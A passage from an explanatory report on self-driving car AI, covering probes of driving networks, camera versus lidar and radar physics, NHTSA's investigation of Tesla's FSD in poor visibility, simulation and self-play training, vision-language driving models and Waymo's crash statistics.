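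The probes predicted where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later by choosing one of 64 squares, each 12.5 metres across. The researchers compared each result with that of a probe on the raw inputs to measure what the network had added. The advantage of the copying network's probes grew until the network had trained on about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off, while its driving scores levelled off at about 20,000. Most of the improvement was in predicting vehicles that went straight, with much less for those that turned.

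With more data, the copying network also learned which vehicles to disregard. After training on 100 scenes, its internal numbers held hardly more information about vehicles that would soon be close than about distant ones. With 10,000 or 80,000 scenes, they held clearly more about the vehicles that would soon be close, but the network still did not distinguish approaching vehicles from those moving away. When the researchers removed all other vehicles from a scene, which should make driving easier, the car left the road more often. More data reduced this fault but did not eliminate it.

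Jeon and colleagues then examined simulated collisions. Up to two seconds before impact, the signal for the vehicle the car was about to hit was weak and spread out. It became concentrated near the car only in the last second. At 50 km/h, a hard stop takes about two seconds, so by then braking could only make the crash less severe. The trial-and-error network crashed far less often, but showed a similar pattern when it did.

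To test whether these forecasts affected the plan, the researchers altered the internal numbers for one vehicle so that the probe read a different future position. They used another probe to read the self-driving car's plan. In most cases they moved the other vehicle's forecast into the car's path, and in the rest they corrected a wrong forecast. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the copying network, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error network and 40 of 64 for the forecasting network. Correcting a wrong forecast often led to a more suitable plan.

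That is direct evidence that planning in these networks depends on internal forecasts of other vehicles. It is weaker evidence that better forecasts would prevent crashes, because only 34 of the 181 cases were corrections, and the researchers read the new plans from a probe instead of letting the cars drive them. The late warnings are more worrying for advocates of learning from recordings. Although these networks received every vehicle's position as an input, the copying network identified the dangerous vehicle too late, even with 80,000 scenes.

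### Whether the results must be readable

Producing readable results can help a network learn even if it doesn't need them to drive. Waymo trained EMMA to write out its reasons along with its path. Listing the objects that mattered, with their coordinates, improved planning by 1.5%, and naming a decision, such as keeping a low speed, improved it by 3.0%. Combining both with a description of what the objects were doing improved it by 6.7%. A general description of the weather and road did not improve planning.

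Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference between having EMMA write the reasons before the path and after it. A network that writes the path first can't use the finished text to choose it, so the benefit of the reasons probably came from learning to produce both. A car short of time could also stop after writing the path.

*PARA-Drive* (2024) applies the same idea to objects, maps and forecasts. Its network produces them in parallel with the plan rather than as steps towards it, which makes it nearly three times as fast. On NAVSIM it scored 84.0, slightly above UniAD, whose planner runs after its other modules.

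The drawback is that a readable output may then be a poor guide to what the planner is responding to. Hu and colleagues found that even UniAD, in some scenes, planned a reasonable path despite failing to detect an object. An engineer therefore can't be sure whether the car will hit the fallen rider by checking whether he is on the list of detected objects.

Readable perception can make the car safer while it drives only if some software acts on it. Waymo's validation layer can block a path, and UniAD's adjustment step can move one. But UniAD's adjustment steers the car away from the rider only if the network has marked the space he is lying in as occupied.

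## Whether data can make up for what cameras miss

A driving network can mark a fallen rider's space as occupied only if its sensors recorded some difference between a lane with the rider in it and an empty one. If fog makes the two images identical, training can't help the network tell them apart. The data processing inequality is the general rule, from information theory, that nothing calculated from an image can contain more information about the scene than the image does. Training can teach a network that fog on a motorway often hides queues, which is a good reason to slow down, but not whether there is a queue ahead today.

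Images usually contain far more information than older software could use, so the rule is less decisive than it seems. Engineers who favour cameras alone are betting that most of the information that seems to be missing is in the images but had not yet been extracted.

### Measuring distance

Two cameras mounted side by side can recover the distance that a single camera does not record. They do it by triangulation, because an object appears at slightly different places in their images. This difference, the disparity, is d = fB/Z, where f is the camera constant used earlier, B is the gap between the cameras and Z is the distance. The software measures d and calculates Z = fB/d. A small error δd in the disparity then causes a distance error of about:

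δZ ≈ Z² · δd ÷ (f·B)

The error grows with the square of the distance. The figures in the table are calculated for a focal length f of 2,000 pixels and software that measures disparity to within a quarter of a pixel.

| Distance to object | Error, cameras 5 cm apart | Error, cameras 30 cm apart | Error, cameras 1.2 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 4 m | 0.7 m | 0.2 m |
| 80 m | 16 m | 2.7 m | 0.7 m |
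| 160 m | 64 m | 10.7 m | 2.7 m |

The middle column is good enough for a rider 40 metres ahead on a city street. It is much less adequate on a motorway, particularly for estimating speed. If software calculates a vehicle's speed from two distances measured half a second apart, each with an independent error of 2.7 metres, the speed is typically wrong by about 27 km/h. Averaging over many frames reduces this error but takes time.

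In the 2021 IEEE Spectrum article *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell University, said that Tesla's forward cameras were too close together for triangulation. He thought the company's network had probably learned to judge depth from other cues in the images.

Lidar's timing error does not grow in this way. Lidar times a laser pulse's round trip, and an error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres at any distance. Waymo says its lidar is precise to millimetres, though a few centimetres would be enough for braking. Lidar does lose detail with distance. If neighbouring pulses are 0.1 degrees apart, they land 7 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so about 120 of them hit a person lying across the lane. At 120 metres, only about 13 do. Thick fog also scatters laser light.

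Radar works through fog and dust because its waves, a few millimetres long, are much larger than the droplets and grains. It measures speed from the change in frequency of the reflected wave, but it measures direction poorly. A beam 4 degrees wide covers 7 metres at 100 metres, or about two lanes, so a simple radar may be unable to tell a car stopped in its lane from one parked on the hard shoulder.

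### What context and motion add

Leaf Jiang, whose company NODAR develops triangulating cameras, told IEEE Spectrum that learned depth can go wrong because an adult 50 metres away may look like a child 25 metres away. If the child is half as tall as the adult, both appear the same height in the image.

But other parts of the image usually differ. With the camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, the adult's feet appear 56 pixels below the horizon and the child's feet 112. If a parked van hides the feet or the road slopes, the network can still use motion. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the adult's image grows by 16% in half a second and the child's by 38%. By then the child is 18 metres away and a hard stop on dry asphalt takes 14 metres, so the network has just enough time.

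The rate at which an object's image grows can be used to calculate the time left before a collision, without estimating the object's size or distance. If the image of a stopped car grows by 10% in half a second, the moving car will reach it in about 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or five seconds.

A network can also learn from examples to partly make up for darkness by averaging over many pixels. Light arrives as separate particles, called photons, and a pixel that collects N of them on average has a random error of about √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day is accurate to 1%, but one that collects 25 at night is accurate only to 20%, which would hide a person in dark clothing who is 10% darker than the road. If the person covers 100 pixels, averaging over them cuts the error to 2%.

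Other sensors can help train a network that will drive without them. Tesla's Andrej Karpathy said in 2021 that the company's camera-only system significantly outperformed its earlier approach after training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video, supplemented with radar data and human labels. This is good evidence that cameras could beat Tesla's combination of cameras and radar, but it doesn't show that they would beat a better combination trained on as much data.

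For ordinary driving, later research supports Karpathy's optimism. Waymo's EMMA, which used only cameras, planned about as well as systems given a scene description prepared with lidar, and the best camera-only networks on NAVSIM now score well above an older network that also uses lidar. These are average scores, though, and the strongest argument for other sensors concerns the conditions in which cameras record least.

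### Fog and glare

Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, so the contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance:

contrast at distance Z = original contrast × exp(−3Z/V)

V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. If V is 50 metres, an object 40 metres away keeps about 9% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 0.25%, which is usually less than the noise in the image. Averaging recovers some of the nearer object and very little of the farther one. Airborne dust has much the same effect. In direct sun, a pixel can reach its maximum reading, after which it records the same value whatever is in front of it.

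A car with only cameras can still drive safely in such conditions if it slows down enough to stop within the distance it can see. With 50 metres of visibility, a half-second response and braking at 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 65 km/h. Radar might allow a higher speed. Either way, the software first has to recognise that its view is poor. This is hard because a grey image with no visible vehicles could be of an empty road under a pale sky or of a queue hidden by fog.

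### The case for cameras alone

Tesla originally chose cameras for economic reasons. Weinberger told IEEE Spectrum that cameras were "dirt cheap compared to lidar", so a carmaker could fit them to every car it sold and collect data from all of them. Lidar has become much cheaper since, but a large fleet is still an advantage.

Supporters of using cameras alone also argue that extra sensors cause conflicts. For example, if only one in 1,000 radar detections of something stationary ahead were a real obstacle, and the rest came from bridges, signs and drain covers, a car that braked every time would be dangerous.

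In clear weather, if cameras that miss one in 100 real obstacles detect nothing, the chance of an obstacle falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000, and the car should carry on. If fog makes the cameras miss 90% of obstacles at that distance, the chance falls only to about one in 1,100, and slowing down is sensible. So a second sensor does harm mainly when software gives each sensor a fixed weight or combines them badly, as Tesla's did when it discarded the radar's detection of a truck. Good fusion is therefore hard to build, which is a practical reason to leave radar out, but it doesn't show that the radar provided no useful information.

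The best-known argument for relying on cameras is that people drive by sight. This shows that visible light carries enough information to drive as well as people do, at least in conditions where people drive well. But people also crash in fog and low sun, and a company that wants its cars to be much safer than human drivers has a reason to give them information that people lack. The comparison is also little evidence that today's cameras and networks can match an eye and a brain.

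Marc Pollefeys, a professor at ETH Zurich who has worked on camera-based driving, told IEEE Spectrum that it is acceptable for an automatic braking system that supports a driver to miss an occasional pedestrian, but not for a car in complete control. He said the chance of three different sensors making the same mistake at once was vanishingly small. That is true only if their failures are nearly independent, which Mobileye's calculation also assumed. He thought that trying to get from a system that mostly works to one that almost never fails just by adding data was "doomed to fail". Tesla now runs some cars with nobody supervising them, so his prediction was too strong, although driving in a few cities with mostly good weather is a mild test of it.

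Waymo takes the opposite view just as firmly. It wrote in a 2026 post that, after more than 200 million miles, "the data is clear" that driverless operation at scale needs more than cameras. The physical reasons it gives are sound, but the post includes no test in which Waymo removed a sensor and measured how much worse the car perceived its surroundings. The mileage shows that three kinds of sensor are enough for Waymo's service, but not that all three are necessary. To show that, Waymo would have to train the same system without lidar or radar, with as much effort, and compare it with the full system in the dark and in bad weather.

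### The US investigation of Tesla

The most detailed public evidence about cameras in poor visibility comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In October 2024, four crashes in reduced visibility prompted it to open a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of Tesla's driver assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD). On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* says the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The case was one of three open investigations of FSD at the time, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

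NHTSA has moved its investigation to a second stage. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. One killed a person and another injured someone.

The suspected defect is in the software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. Tesla's cars have had this software since the company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

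Radar is best at detecting vehicles ahead, and glare and dust hardly affect it. It could plausibly have prevented some of these crashes, but NHTSA has not published a test of this. Nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in fog or low sun, or how often people crash in the same conditions, so the nine crashes can't be converted to a rate or compared with human driving. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

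### Tesla's remedies

Tesla has made two improvements. The first is to the warning software. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023 to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about both the original and updated versions.

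The second improvement is to the images. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a technique it called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Cameras normally convert their raw readings into a picture suited to human eyes, which discards some of the differences between very bright or very dark areas. If a sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness and the finished picture only 256, each level in the picture stands for 16 in the raw data on average. A network that uses the raw readings could therefore detect a car that glare hides in the picture. It couldn't recover anything from pixels already at their maximum, and fog removes much of the contrast before the light reaches the lens.

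In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which cars have photon counting, how the company tested it, and whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. NHTSA has not made the document's contents public.

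Tesla's warning software seems to be a trained classifier, since NHTSA asks for the size of its training set, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and its counts of false alarms and missed detections. More recordings could well improve this software, because a network can learn to recognise a useless image, even though it can't learn to detect a lorry that left no trace in it.

Engineers still have to choose how readily the software warns the driver. If low sun dazzles the cameras for one minute in every 100 of driving, and the software raises a false alarm in 2% of normal minutes, about two-thirds of its alerts will be false even if it catches every real case. Drivers soon ignore warnings that are usually false. In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less prominent by changing the colour from red to yellow and removing the chime, and the agency has asked why. It has also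 asked Tesla to justify public statements that might lead drivers to expect no trouble, such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

The investigation covers supervised FSD, in which a driver can act on a warning. Tesla's robotaxis have no driver to alert, so their software has to respond to a degraded view by slowing down or stopping.

Much of Tesla's evidence may stay private. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire reply, so no public version exists. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave Tesla six more weeks, until September 23, to submit eight of its 24 answers, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us".

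NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The answer was due on August 12 and would be the most direct measure yet of what Tesla's cameras miss. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, and by early December NHTSA had apparently done neither.

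## Whether simulation and general knowledge can supply rare events

Good sensors are of little use in an emergency if the network has never learned what to do, and even a large fleet records most kinds of emergency rarely or never. Engineers can try to fill this gap by simulating the missing events and training the network on them. They can also start with a network that has already learned about police officers and burning vehicles from images and text unrelated to driving.

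### Rebuilding and altering a recorded scene

Companies that simulate emergencies usually begin with a recording. According to kashyap7x's *World Modeling for Physical AI*, self-driving companies already rebuild recorded scenes, alter the traffic in them and use the results to train or test their software. *World Engine* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and elsewhere, is the fullest public account of the method.

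One method first trains a network to copy recorded driving, then checks the network's planned paths against the same recordings in a simple simulator that represents road users as boxes. If a path hits a box or leaves the road, the scene is worth practising. Mobileye's scenario boosting also starts from failures like these.

Software then rebuilds the scene from its camera images and lidar points using Gaussian splatting, as Tesla does. It stores each moving object separately from the street, so engineers can move or delete a van and produce the images that the car's cameras would have recorded. Another network, a diffusion model, controls the traffic by refining random numbers step by step into plausible paths for all the vehicles. Engineers can give a vehicle a destination or push the result towards a near-collision, turning one recorded cut-in into hundreds of variations.

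The car then practises by reinforcement learning, which makes actions with better outcomes more likely. World Engine rewards avoiding collisions, driving smoothly and making progress. This practice can also cover events missing from a recording, such as a fallen rider rolling over as the car passes.

Training only on emergencies could spoil ordinary driving, so World Engine also penalises the network for departing from what it learned from recordings. The usual form of this penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The best new probability of each action is then:

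new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ λ)

Suppose λ is 1 and the network brakes for a certain cut-in only 20% of the time. If not braking causes a crash with a reward of −10, the chance of braking rises to almost 100%. If not braking only makes the ride slightly less comfortable, with a reward of −0.1, the chance rises to just 22%. The network therefore changes much more in situations where its choice has a large effect on the reward.

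### What World Engine measured

Li, Chen and colleagues tested the method on rare scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings. Each test lasted four seconds, and the car succeeded if it hit nothing and stayed on the road. The progress score measured how well the car kept moving along its route.

| Further training | Success in rare scenes | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
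| Recordings of ordinary driving | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Simulated replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Simulated rare scenes that respond to the car | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| The same, with altered traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Further training on recordings, even of rare scenes, didn't help the car avoid crashes. Simulated replays helped a good deal, but the car also made much less progress, so it had partly learned to hold back. Only the full method raised the success rate that much without reducing progress. It also did better than doubling the number of recordings in the original training. The researchers estimate that matching it with recordings alone would take roughly ten times as many, but they extrapolated that figure well beyond their largest training set.

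These tests ran in the same kind of rebuilt scene that the network had trained in, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the simulator. A trial on Huawei's driving software, which more than a million vehicles use, is better evidence. The researchers trained a network on over 80,000 hours of driving, trained it further with World Engine and tested it on the car's own computer in Huawei's simulator. Collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5% over 643 test cases, but collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by only 15.8%, and collisions with moving objects in nearly 11,000 ordinary cases fell by 13.2%. On World Engine's project page, the researchers present the 45.5% figure as a cut in collisions generally.

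They also drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai. A safety driver had to take over once with the original network and never with the retrained one. This is very weak evidence of a difference between the networks, because a car that needs one takeover every 200 kilometres on average will still complete 37% of 200-kilometre trips without any.

The method can find only failures that the recordings contain. It also depends on explicit perception, because it needs a box around every moving object to rebuild the scene and detect collisions. If the labels omit a fallen rider, a path over him counts as safe and the software never selects the scene for practice. The rebuilt images also get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, and the simulated traffic is least realistic for pedestrians and cyclists. Repeated rounds of practice tended to make the researchers' small network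 unstable, so they couldn't simply keep finding and correcting failures.

### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, usually as video, from past images and the car's planned path. It can produce views that no camera recorded, but a model trained on human driving predicts dangerous outcomes poorly, because recorded drives nearly always end safely. In an example from *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier world model, Vista, was given a path that left the road and generated a video that didn't follow it. A driving system trained in such a simulation might learn that steering at a fallen rider does no harm.

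ReSim was trained on both real and simulated driving so that its data would include crashes and bad driving. It used about 4 million clips of real driving from the web, 85,000 clips with precisely recorded paths, and 88,000 clips from CARLA, a conventional simulator with computer-drawn streets. In some of the CARLA clips, software chose the steering and speed at random, so the car drove into things and off the road. The network learned what streets look like from the real clips and what happens when a car drives badly from the simulated ones.

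To test ReSim, the researchers used Waymo recordings that the network had not trained on and measured how much the path in each generated video differed from the requested path, which a human driver had taken. Vista scored 1.89, ReSim without the CARLA clips 1.18, and the full version 0.86. Real video scored 0.58, which is about the best possible score. For dangerous paths, the researchers instead asked people to choose between videos from different models, and most preferred ReSim's. People can judge whether a crash looks right, but they can't tell whether the car would have stopped a metre earlier.

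Yang and colleagues also trained a network to score the generated videos, using CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults. The software could then predict the outcomes of several planners' paths and pick the best. On NAVSIM, this gave a score 55% higher than that of the planners it chose from, but those planners were weak.

In February, Waymo (2026) announced a more ambitious simulator, a world model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose network for generating interactive scenes. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo adapted it to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather or the road layout, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo says generated scenes also stay realistic when the simulated car takes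 a very different route, whereas scenes rebuilt from recordings break down because no camera recorded those views.

The announcement contains demonstrations but no measurements, so it doesn't show how closely the generated lidar matches a real sensor's readings or whether practising on such scenes reduced any kind of failure. A network that has learned from ordinary video what elephants look like still has to infer how a laser reflects off one, so these scenes are probably better for testing the car's decisions than its perception. Engineers also have to think of a scene before they can generate it, and the car is least prepared for the scenes nobody thinks to describe.

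Waymo doesn't treat simulation as a replacement for driving. In an earlier post, it wrote that "no amount of simulation", manual driving or testing with a safety driver can reproduce what its cars encounter when they drive themselves. Waymo has a reason to stress the value of driverless miles, since it has more of them than its rivals, but it also has one of the most advanced simulators in the industry.

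### Cars that learn from one another

Simulated cars can also learn without any recorded human driving. In self-play, copies of the same network drive all the vehicles and learn by trial and error. As the network improves, the other vehicles also drive better, and the situations become harder without anyone designing them.

The largest published attempt is GigaFlow, developed at Apple and described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). Its network drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation in less than ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated world held up to 150 road users, which earned rewards for reaching their destinations and keeping to their lanes, and penalties for collisions and running red lights. The researchers varied the size of these rewards and penalties at random, so some drivers were cautious,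 others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. No driver could tell how another would behave, so the network had to learn to handle all of them.

GigaFlow then beat the best previous systems on three standard tests of driving decisions, two of them based on recorded real traffic, although it hadn't trained on any of them. In 44,097 scenes based on Waymo recordings, it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because the test's simulated drivers swerved into it or because a scene began with a collision already under way. In a longer simulation, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, which the researchers compare with the US average of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But GigaFlow was driving among copies of itself, all set to put safety first.

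GigaFlow's input was a list of nearby road users, with their sizes, positions, directions and speeds, along with points marking the lanes and road edges, and the state of the traffic lights. It had no camera, lidar or radar. The researchers added some random error to the simulation and hid some road users from view, but the system never had to find a rider in an image. The researchers say their work largely leaves perception out. GigaFlow therefore shows that a car can learn to make good driving decisions without recordings of people driving, provided something else supplies an accurate description of the scene.

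GigaFlow's world is also much simpler than a real street. According to *SHRED* (2026), its pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its vehicles. A stationary obstacle is a vehicle that never moves. A fallen rider would be a stationary box, and GigaFlow could not simulate him getting up and staggering towards the kerb. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that all of GigaFlow's maps were artificial. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), researchers who hope to run a self-driving car in Tartu, Estonia, tried to reproduce GigaFlow's results with other software. Their networks did not perform as well, although the researchers had also changed parts of the training.

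Cars trained only with one another may also develop habits that people don't share. When two cars meet on a narrow street, a rule such as "the longer car goes first" works if everyone follows it, but a human driver who doesn't know it may pull out at the wrong moment. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes such conventions as effective but alien, and adds a small amount of recorded driving to prevent them. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a network trained on human driving to reward the simulated cars for behaving as people do. GigaFlow did fairly well without either remedy, scoring higher on a Waymo test of realistic traffic than several systems trained on recordings.

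### From object lists to camera images

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) tried to extend self-play to driving from camera images. They first trained a teacher network on object lists, much as in GigaFlow. A student network then drove every vehicle in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws the view from each car using plain blocks for road users and obstacles, flat strips for lane lines and small spheres for traffic lights. Whenever the student reached a new situation, the teacher supplied the path to follow, as the expert does in DAgger. A network that learned from the drawings by trial and error instead took about 3,000 times as many steps to reach the same score.

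The student still had to learn to use real cameras. The researchers paired real photographs with Gigapixel drawings of the same scenes. They then retrained only the part of the network that processes images, until it produced much the same internal numbers for both, and left the part that plans the path unchanged.

Rowe and colleagues then tested the self-play network in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from recordings of real streets. It scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a network of the same design that had copied human drivers. With a simpler design, self-play raised the score from 20.7 to 33.2. In the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, the network that had copied people did better, scoring 32.5 to the self-play network's 21.6. They found that it tended to drive fast and so escaped, while the self-play network gave way and often got stuck. When the networks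 hit something, the self-play one was travelling at about 2 m/s on average and the other at 5.3 m/s.

The step from drawings to photographs mattered as much as the self-play. When the researchers stopped requiring the internal numbers to match, the simpler network's score fell from 33.2 to 18.5, below the score achieved by copying people. The resulting car needs no list of objects while it drives, but training it still requires one, because the matching drawings come from recordings in which people or software have already marked the objects and lanes. Self-play taught the network what to do about a block in its lane, but the network learned from these labelled scenes that a rider in a photograph counts as a block. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Gigapixel doesn't include debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting.

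### Knowledge from outside driving

Chris Urmson said in 2014 that Google's car would not recognise a police officer waving for traffic to stop. A detector might report a person standing 20 metres ahead, but the training set might have no recording that shows what to do next. A vision-language model has a better chance of recognising the gesture because the images and text it trained on include many officers directing traffic, so it can associate a raised palm with the word "stop" before it is trained on any driving clips. It might also associate a burning vehicle with the risk of an explosion.

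A car needs to know whom a gesture is meant for as well as what it means. The officer may be signalling to vehicles in the other lane, so the car has to judge where he is standing and which way he is facing. Vision-language models are weaker at this than at interpreting the gesture. Waymo found that its research network, EMMA, reasoned poorly about space. These models can also describe events that did not happen, such as the car running a red light in the earlier example.

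NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the most thoroughly documented attempt to use this kind of knowledge for driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first, an earlier version of the model that Cercola and colleagues later tested. This first model takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and plans its path for the next six seconds.

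NVIDIA's researchers thought earlier datasets of written driving explanations were too vague to be useful. Some explanations said only that the car should be cautious, or gave sunny weather as a reason. Others mentioned things that happened later in the clip, which the driver could not have known. The researchers therefore prepared new explanations, each linking a specific decision to something visible at the time.

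Training on these explanations helped most in difficult scenes, where the average error over six seconds was 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 for the same model trained only on paths. On a less difficult set, the errors were 0.79 and 0.83 metres. Both tests were open-loop and counted only the best of six proposed paths, so they don't show whether the car would have chosen that one. In closed-loop simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than with a version that produced only paths.

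A model that copies written explanations can still get them wrong. NVIDIA's researchers warn that it "may hallucinate causal factors not present in the scene" or give a reason that contradicts its path. They tried to correct this with reinforcement learning. A separate reasoning model graded each explanation from 0 to 5, a simple program checked whether it matched the planned path, and the training also rewarded smooth, safe paths. The grades rose by 45%, and agreement between explanation and path rose by 37%.

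Some of the rise in grades may reflect the grading model's biases, because the researchers used a reasoning model as the judge in both training and evaluation. Agreement between the written reasoning and the driving also doesn't show that the reasoning is true, since a model that imagines a green light and drives on is consistent. In Cercola and colleagues' tests of the later version, the written reasoning had little effect on the path, which suggests that the link between them remained weak even after this kind of training.

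Speed has turned out to be less of a problem than critics expected, at least for smaller models. Writing out a path as text, one number at a time, would be slow, so Alpamayo uses a separate, smaller network to produce it. The whole calculation takes 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. NVIDIA also used the model to drive a car on city streets.

Larger models contain more knowledge but can't respond in the time available. NVIDIA has since produced Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion weights, and techedt's *NVIDIA introduces 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super model for level 4 robotaxi development* describes it as a teacher from which carmakers can train smaller models to run in the car. Waymo trains smaller models from its own large ones in much the same way. The small model learns by imitating the large one's answers on a chosen set of scenes. If none of those scenes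 shows a burning vehicle, the small model may lack the knowledge that made the large one attractive.

### Waymo's test of rare scenes

Waymo designed its WOD-E2E dataset to test how well end-to-end systems handle unusual situations. Its 4,021 short clips, each with images from eight cameras, cover 11 categories, from construction zones to cyclists losing control.

Xu and colleagues call these scenes rare because all the categories together make up less than 0.03% of the miles they searched. If each scene lasts 20 seconds at 30 mph, it covers a sixth of a mile, and one would occur about every 500 miles. Many drivers would meet one every few weeks. A collision like the one in San Francisco is at least 20,000 times rarer, by Cruise's estimate. Good results on WOD-E2E are therefore evidence about awkward situations that a fleet could record in large numbers, but not about events that no fleet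 has recorded.

The dataset has its own scoring method because older methods need a box around every obstacle, and a box around a flock of birds isn't useful. At the critical moment in each clip, people rate three possible paths from 0 to 10. A system's path gets the same score as one of these paths if it is close enough to that path after both three and five seconds, and a lower score if it is further away. The table shows results that teams submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard.

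| System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Vision-language model, trained to raise this score | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language model | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language model, trained to match recorded paths | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.54 |

Poutine, a vision-language model, came first, but another vision-language model did barely better than a small network with no knowledge of language. Xu and colleagues think reasoning in words helps a model learn from other driving datasets, and they attribute much of Poutine's lead to reinforcement learning that used the score as its reward. The systems also trained on different data, so we can't tell from the table how much general knowledge contributed.

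The scoring also allows errors large enough to matter for a fallen rider. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, a path counts as close enough to a rated path if it is within 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds. After five seconds, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. If the best-rated path stops 3 metres short of the rider, a path that continues for another 4 metres could still earn full marks, although the car would have hit him.

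## What has happened on public roads

The best evidence of how often self-driving cars hurt people comes from driverless cars in real traffic, because scores on recorded scenes can't measure it. Waymo has by far the longest driverless record. It reports on its safety page that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Tesla's driverless record is far shorter, because people have supervised nearly all the driving its software has done.

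### How many miles show that a car is safe

Serious crashes are rare even with human drivers, so a short record without a crash is weak evidence of safety. If crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is exp(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A company whose cars have had no crash in n miles can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

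Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a driverless car does no worse would take 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the car's death rate to within 20% would require enough driving for about 96 deaths to occur. At the human rate, that is 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

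Waymo's total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. The test allows no deaths over that distance, but Waymo's page combines deaths with serious injuries, so readers can't tell from the page alone whether the company has passed. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo has changed its software many times, and a release in August 2025 introduced a new fault around school buses.

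Crashes that injure someone are hundreds of times more common than deaths, so a company needs far fewer miles to measure its injury rate.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, using police crash records and state estimates of the miles people drive. It weights the human rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

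| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

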